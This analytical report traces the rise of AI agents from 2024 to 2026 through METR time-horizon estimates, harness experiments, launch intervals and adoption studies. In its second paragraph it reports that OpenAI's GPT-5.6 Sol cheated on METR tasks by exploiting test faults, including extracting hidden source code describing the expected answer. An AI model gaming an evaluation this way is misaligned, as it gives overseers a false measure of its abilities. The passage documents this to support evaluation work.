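METR's results for Opus 4.6 provide another check on the idea of independent steps. If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of work, a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would imply a horizon of almost four hours at 80%. METR's fitted curve put it at a little over one hour, because the model failed more short tasks than a constant rate implies. Part of this gap comes from the curve fitting, since a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over two, still less than the nearly three hours that a constant rate predicts.

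For models released later in 2026, METR treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable because too few tasks are hard enough to separate the strongest models. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a fault in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same simple harness.

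*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new test includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these tasks, models had to design an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Office agents depend on this kind of judgement much more than coding agents do, so time horizons measured on software tasks are a poor guide to when office products became possible.

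Work inside AI companies also looks harder than METR's earlier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In October they could do 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR estimated in March that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours. That is far from OpenAI's 23% on much shorter tasks in the same month, though the models and tasks were different.

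In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that benchmark-based horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work, and that the gap is growing. His objection is strongest against forecasting with them. They remain useful for ranking models evaluated on the same test, and a comparison with launch dates requires only that ranking.

### Sudden jumps or a smooth trend?

In January, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration on several measures, seemingly around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that the measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

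Most of the early agents launched between October 2024 and July 2025, shortly after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reasoning models can't explain the first of these launches, because Anthropic's computer use ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Deep Research ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and neither was a reasoning model. The link between reasoning models and launches is more convincing from January 2025, when OpenAI began launching agents whose models it had trained with reinforcement learning, including Operator, deep research and Codex.

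In 2025, agent launches didn't always coincide with the largest gains. The horizon doubled in less than two months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, and OpenAI launched Codex CLI with o3. The horizon then rose by more than three-quarters with GPT-5, but OpenAI launched no major new agent with that model. ChatGPT agent had come out three weeks earlier. Claude Cowork launched without a new model.

Training a model for one product didn't produce an obvious jump in capability either. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of the models OpenAI made for Codex, at 162 minutes and called it an "on-trend improvement" on GPT-5. The confidence interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so a fairly large jump could have gone unnoticed. The intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 overlap even though o3's estimate is twice as high.

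Even the faster trend since 2024 depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. When METR added and revised tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Steady improvement in the models is a simpler explanation than a sudden jump, and it can still produce a burst of launches. A product becomes much more useful once its agent succeeds often enough to save the user time, and agents for coding, browsing and research could reach that point within a few months of each other.

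### Testing the model and the harness separately

The best way to separate the model's contribution from the harness's is to run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks. METR did this when it replaced Vivaria, its own evaluation software, with Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. The switch also changed the harness, including its prompts. The table gives the 50% time horizons on the new task set, with confidence intervals.

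| Set-up | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 6 minutes (3–12) | 56 minutes (32–90) | 116 minutes (72–192) |
| Inspect | 5 minutes (3–10) | 57 minutes (30–101) | 119 minutes (73–201) |

Changing the model made about a twentyfold difference, while changing the set-up made almost none. The set-up mattered somewhat more on METR's older tasks. GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better in Vivaria, where o3's time horizon was 94 minutes instead of 78.

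In February 2026, METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with its own two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Both of METR's harnesses were general research tools, so a commercial coding harness might do better. ReAct is a plain agent loop. Triframe is more elaborate. Before each action, one copy of the model generates advice, several others generate possible actions, and another group rates those actions.

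METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. It then repeatedly drew random samples from the results to check whether any differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may be slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, soon after both came out, and found no major improvement over its own harness.

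METR raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million to check whether it had run out of tokens, and the result barely changed. A stronger reason to be cautious about the result is that Anthropic and OpenAI designed their products for use with a programmer present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though no user was there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept following its first plan after that plan had stopped working, which a person might have noticed. The experiment therefore shows that Claude Code didn't let the model complete longer tasks alone, but it didn't measure how much Claude Code helps someone who is watching.

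Other experiments have found that changing the harness has large effects. SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's SWE-bench score more than ninefold compared with a single prompt, and much of that gain came from letting the model run commands at all. A new harness adds less when the model already has a basic loop with a command line, as it did in both of METR's comparisons. A new harness is therefore a plausible cause of Devin's launch in March 2024, when few products had such a loop, but a less plausible cause of the later growth in coding ability.

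A mature model can still depend heavily on its harness in an unfamiliar setting. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to solve new puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that rival developers can't use and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness. A company that quotes only the higher score credits the model with a gain that came from the harness.

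### Rivals, prices and demand

A better model can make a product possible without determining when the company launches it. Google released Deep Research 53 days before OpenAI released a product with the same name, and Claude Code preceded OpenAI's Codex CLI by less than two months. OpenAI may have hurried both launches, but it had probably started work on both products before its competitors released theirs. It had to train a special model for deep research, and it is unlikely to have done all of that in 53 days.

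The Chinese company DeepSeek put similar pressure on OpenAI when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model that anyone could download, and it was much cheaper to use than o1. Operator launched three days later, but R1 can't have prompted it, because OpenAI had been planning Operator since at least November. Deep research launched 13 days after R1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in late January that the company would bring some releases forward because of the new competition, though he didn't say which. R1 may have changed the launch date of deep research, but it did little to make the product possible.

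Anthropic charged the same price per token for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as for its predecessor, and kept that price for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so falling prices don't explain the first Claude agents. Customers got more capability per dollar because the models improved.

Discounts for repeated text probably mattered more to the cost of running an agent, because an agent sends its whole history to the model at every step. If a coding agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history, it sends about 2.55 million tokens in total, although only 100,000 of them are new. At the $1.50 per million tokens that OpenAI charged in May 2025 for its small Codex model, the input would cost $3.83. OpenAI's 75% discount on text that the model had already processed would reduce this to about $1.07. Such savings make long tasks affordable, but they don't explain why products launched when they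 did.

By 2026 some people used agents very heavily when someone else paid. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI's staff don't pay those prices themselves.

Demand had the clearest influence on the office products, because people were already using Claude Code and Codex for work other than programming. Better models had made those uses practical over the preceding year. The companies launched the products once they saw that customers wanted an agent they could use without a terminal.

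## How compressed was the move from chat assistants to agents?

Developers quickly changed what they sold, launching six new agents in 113 days between January and May 2025. But most were previews, and general availability was spread over most of a year. Use has changed less evenly. By February 2026, coding agents had left traces in at least 22% of a large sample of active GitHub projects. But in the four weeks to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of the people using OpenAI's products on personal accounts had used Codex.

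### Intervals between launches

| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Operator | 785 |
| Devin's announcement | ChatGPT agent | 492 |
| Claude computer use | ChatGPT agent | 268 |
| Operator | Codex in the cloud | 113 |

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, 785 days after its first chat assistant, ChatGPT. AutoGPT, an open-source agent, came out in March 2023, only 120 days after ChatGPT. But AutoGPT was a free experiment that rarely finished its tasks, so Operator is the better end point for measuring the time between products.

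The 492-day count runs from an announcement to a product subscribers could use. If it starts instead on the day any engineering team could buy Devin, it falls to 219 days. The 268-day count runs from a tool only programmers could use to a product for ordinary subscribers.

Within the 113 days, OpenAI launched Operator, deep research, Codex CLI and the cloud version of Codex. In the same period, Anthropic launched Claude Code, Butterfly Effect launched Manus, and Cognition released Devin 2.0, a new version of an existing agent. Four of the six new products came from OpenAI, so the clustering of launches partly reflects one company's schedule.

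Early 2025 was only slightly busier than the months around it. The 113 days from Operator to cloud Codex look crowded partly because that interval starts and ends on a launch. In the 113 days before Operator, companies launched four of the main agents: Claude computer use and Google's Deep Research, Project Mariner and Jules. In the 113 days after cloud Codex, they launched about three: Gemini CLI, ChatGPT agent and Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. The sharper change came in October 2024. None of the main agents launched in the 224 days between Devin's announcement and Claude computer use, but after that a new one launched every few weeks.

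### From preview to general availability

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) dates Claude Code's general release to 22 May 2025, 87 days after its preview. The date for Codex is still provisional, so the table gives a range.

| Product | First announced | Days until general availability |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | March 2024 | 273 |
| Jules | December 2024 | 238 |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | 87 |
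| Codex in the cloud | May 2025 | 138–168 |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | 87 |

The wait got shorter after the first two products but didn't keep shrinking. Codex took longer than Claude Code, and Anthropic took exactly as long with Cowork in 2026 as it had with Claude Code a year earlier. There are only five products from four companies, so the differences may reflect each company's habits more than a trend.

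The table also leaves out products that never reached that stage. Google closed Project Mariner after 509 days without dropping the prototype label. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise browsing agents, excluded Mariner because it was still in beta and couldn't complete the study's tasks.

People's access during the wait changed more than the length of the wait. Most engineers had to wait for Devin, while many subscribers could use Codex from its first day. By then, a preview was often effectively a released product.

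The cluster of early 2025 doesn't survive if previews are excluded. Operator, Claude Code and cloud Codex were all research previews, and Manus was open only to invited users. That leaves deep research, plus Codex CLI and Devin 2.0, whose status is arguable. The clearest general releases are spread out instead:

- **December 2024:** Devin and Google's Deep Research
- **February 2025:** deep research in ChatGPT
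- **May 2025:** Claude Code
- **July 2025:** ChatGPT agent
- **August 2025:** Jules
- **October 2025:** Comet and, provisionally, Codex

Eight finished agent products came out in about ten months, or one every five or six weeks, with no burst in early 2025. The change was still fast, because almost none of them had been on general sale at the start of December 2024.

### An independent count

These intervals depend on which products count as the main ones. Staufer and colleagues chose products by fixed rules, which makes their Index a useful check. An agent qualified if it could make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer, work from a general goal and handle varied tasks. It also had to be open to the public and usable without programming skills, and it needed a large following or a developer that was prominent or highly valued.

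Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates, of which 30 qualified as of 31 December 2025. Of those 30, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. The researchers describe a surge of releases in late 2024 and 2025, which fits the dates above.

The count has two weaknesses as a measure of speed, and both skew the dates towards recent years. It treats an old product with new features, such as ChatGPT, much like a new product. It also leaves out agents that had closed by the end of 2025, such as Operator.

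The Index also covers more of the market than a list of famous launches does. Of its 30 products, 13 are tools that companies use to automate business processes, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, 12 are chat products with agent tools, and only five work mainly through a browser or a device's screen. Almost all 30 rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Most of the companies therefore didn't have to train a model first, which helps explain how so many could launch agents at around the same time.

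*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition, can't be used to measure how fast the number of agents grew, because it had broader criteria and included systems from academic groups, most of which wouldn't qualify for the later list.

### Coding agents on GitHub

Coding agents offer the best evidence of actual use because they often leave traces in public code. An agent may add itself as co-author of a change, or a programmer may save a file of instructions for it, such as CLAUDE.md. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched for such traces in 128,018 GitHub projects. Each project had at least 10 stars (bookmarks from other users), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and had been active in the three months before sampling in August 2025.

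By 21 February 2026, 15,467 projects had agent files or settings that referred to them. Another 12,951 had no such files but contained changes that an agent had helped write. Together they make up 22.2% of the sample.

This figure is probably too low, because programmers can switch the traces off. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If the same share is visible in projects without files, the 12,951 found there represent about 21,220 that used agents, and the total rises to 28.7%. Nobody can check that assumption directly. False positives are a smaller concern. The team inspected about 1,200 flagged files, commits and pull requests by hand and found very few clear mistakes.

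An early run of the analysis found extremely limited adoption in 2024, and Robbes and colleagues say rapid growth began in March 2025. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the same team put the share at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. So coding agents went from being rare to appearing in roughly a quarter of these projects within about a year of Claude Code's preview.

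However, a single trace is enough for a project to count. Agents helped with a handful of changes in some projects and with most changes in others. The 22% therefore measures how many projects had tried an agent, and is a poor measure of how much of their code agents wrote.

The sample also leaves out new projects, where agents seem to be much more common. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes agents as "already ubiquitous" in its sample and reports that they built a large proportion of the projects almost entirely. Developers starting a new project have no established workflow to change, and they may have started it because an agent made it easy.

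The companies' own figures also show fast growth in 2026. Anthropic says the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academic collaborators, reports that OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly Codex users in July, so Codex probably had about a million or fewer at the start of the year. Most of the growth in users therefore came well after the launches of early 2025.

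No comparable series exists for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's release notes record when each plan got access, but not how many people used it. There is even less early evidence on Claude computer use. The only usage figure in its AI Agent Index entry is 7,100 stars on the GitHub project containing Anthropic's demonstration code, and stars indicate interest rather than use.

### Browser agents and their first users

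Agents for the general public started more slowly. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), researchers watched people who had never used an agent try Operator and Manus. Many weren't sure what an agent could do, how much detail to give it or what to do while it worked. Participants were often pleased with the results, even when a task had failed, but novelty may partly explain this.

People who answer surveys for money have an obvious reason to hand the work to an agent. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) looked for signs of AI use in survey responses from July and August 2025, when ChatGPT agent was reaching subscribers. The researchers don't believe any participant used a browser agent. Usage limits and subscription costs made agents less practical than asking a chat assistant for answers. The agents also weren't very dependable at this work. When the researchers tested three in February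 2026, Perplexity's finished the survey in only seven of 30 attempts.

The largest study of a browser agent comes from Perplexity itself. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed data from millions of users of its Comet browser between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Perplexity first opened Comet to subscribers on its $200 plan and some people from a waitlist, then to subscribers on its $20 plan in August and to everyone else on 2 October. The table groups users by when they got access, and an "adopter" is anyone who used the agent at least once.

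| Access from | Share of Comet users | Share of agent adopters | Share of agent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 4.3% | 7.7% | 18.9% |
| 13 August | 28.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| 2 October | 67.4% | 54.2% | 32.7% |

About 60% of adopters first used the agent after general access began, although that period covered only the last three weeks of a fifteen-week study. For this product, the date of general access is therefore a much better guide than the launch date to when most people started. Even some people with access since the summer didn't try the agent until October.

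The paper reports that the average user in the July group made nine times as many agent requests as the average user in the October group. But the July group had about five times as long to make them, so its users may have made less than twice as many requests per day of access. The July group had also paid $200 a month or joined a waitlist, so we would expect heavier use.

People's requests were fairly modest. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9% of requests, followed by summarising research and editing documents. Personal use made up 55% of requests, professional use 30% and education 16%. The study excluded company accounts, so it probably understates use at work. Yang and colleagues also found that requests shifted over time from travel and entertainment towards productivity, study and careers.

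*How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that earlier studies focus on US-based platforms, so little is known about how people use agents on Chinese ones.

### How much people delegate

A person can use an agent every day and still give it only small jobs. In early 2026, Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. According to Latent Space, the median and almost every other percentile below the 99th barely changed over several months.

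Only the longest 0.1% of turns grew longer. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* quotes Anthropic's finding that these turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. They have shortened somewhat since mid-January 2026, possibly because many new users joined or because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The smooth rise is its strongest evidence, since better models alone would probably have caused jumps.

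A second argument is weaker because it compares an agent's working time with a human's. Anthropic contrasts a turn of about 42 minutes, near the top of the range, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours. An agent that works several times faster than a human could finish a task of several hours in 42 minutes, so both figures could be right even if some users already push the model close to its limit.

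Users give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. With experience, this rises to more than 40% according to jc-aiwiki's account of the study, or more than 50% according to Latent Space's. Experienced users also interrupt the agent almost twice as often as new ones. They seem to supervise it differently rather than less, watching and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every action.

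The Greek Courier's 2026 repost of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff were using their own company's product, and both the model and the software around it improved over those months.

Codex data suggest that the size of the jobs people hand over changed faster. Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. The requests came from a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

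| Codex users who sent at least one request that would take a person | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The twelvefold rise in day-long requests in five months exaggerates the change in typical use. Someone who sends 200 requests a month is more likely to include a very large one than someone who sends 20, so the percentages would rise even if people only sent more requests of the same kind. The estimates also describe what users asked for, not whether Codex delivered it.

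The Codex and Claude Code results can both be right. Johnston and colleagues found that people tend to put the biggest job at the start of a conversation. The first message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. A user might ask Codex to build a whole application and then send a dozen small corrections, so the median turn would stay short even as the largest job grew.

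Time spent is harder to interpret. In a report based on about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic says that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that average could include many light users. Most Codex users outside OpenAI used it only intermittently during the day, and the growth in running time was concentrated among the heaviest users.

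### Use inside companies

Companies have moved from trying agents to using them more widely, but only a minority report an effect on earnings. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In the same survey, 37% of respondents reported some effect on earnings, about the same as a year earlier.

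The flat earnings figure could mean that agents don't save much once people have checked and corrected their work, or that companies haven't yet reorganised around them. Johnston and colleagues favour the second explanation and compare agents with electric motors. Early factories replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same layout, so they gained little. The larger gains came decades later, when owners gave machines their own small motors and rearranged the factory floor. Johnston and colleagues expect agents to spread faster because trying a new way of working costs much less than rebuilding a factory.

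The comparison is plausible, but people could use it to explain away any disappointing result for years. Survey answers can't show whether it is right either, because a company that began scaling agents in 2026 is unlikely to have measured their effect on earnings by August.

### Where chat still dominates

The move to agents looks rapid from the products on sale, but what most people delegate seems to have changed much more slowly. Johnston and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they could see how the same people used both ChatGPT and Codex. Their figures cover the weeks before 11 June 2026.

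| | Personal accounts | Company accounts | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of either product who had used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Share of all generated text that came from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

In companies, Codex produced most of the text even though fewer than one in five users had used it. Agents write far more than chat assistants do, and a small number of people use them heavily. Among company users whose job titles were known, Codex produced 88.3% of all engineers' text but 26.8% of the average engineer's. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. Measuring adoption by volume of text would therefore greatly overstate how many people had switched to agents.

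Chat was still the normal way to use AI for almost everyone with a personal account, and for most people in non-technical jobs. But the division between ChatGPT and Codex doesn't exactly match the division between chat and agents. About 40% of exchanges with Codex involved no tool. ChatGPT used at least one outside tool in 21.9% of its replies, and some of that was agent work, such as deep research, so the share of people who had used some kind of agent was higher than the share who had used Codex.

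OpenAI's staff show how fast people can switch to agents under ideal conditions. In January 2026, its legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of their AI-generated text, and within another month about 75%. Staff had unlimited use, and the company ran training sessions to encourage them. Other organisations had access to similar models but moved much more slowly, which suggests that cost, permissions, training and the type of work now limit adoption at least as much as the models' abilities do.

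These figures predate ChatGPT Work, dots and the version of Claude that offers Cowork's abilities in every conversation. Those products make agents available to people who would never have opened Codex. They also make it harder to count how many people have moved from chat assistants to agents, because someone typing in an ordinary chat window may no longer know, or need to know, that an agent is handling the request.
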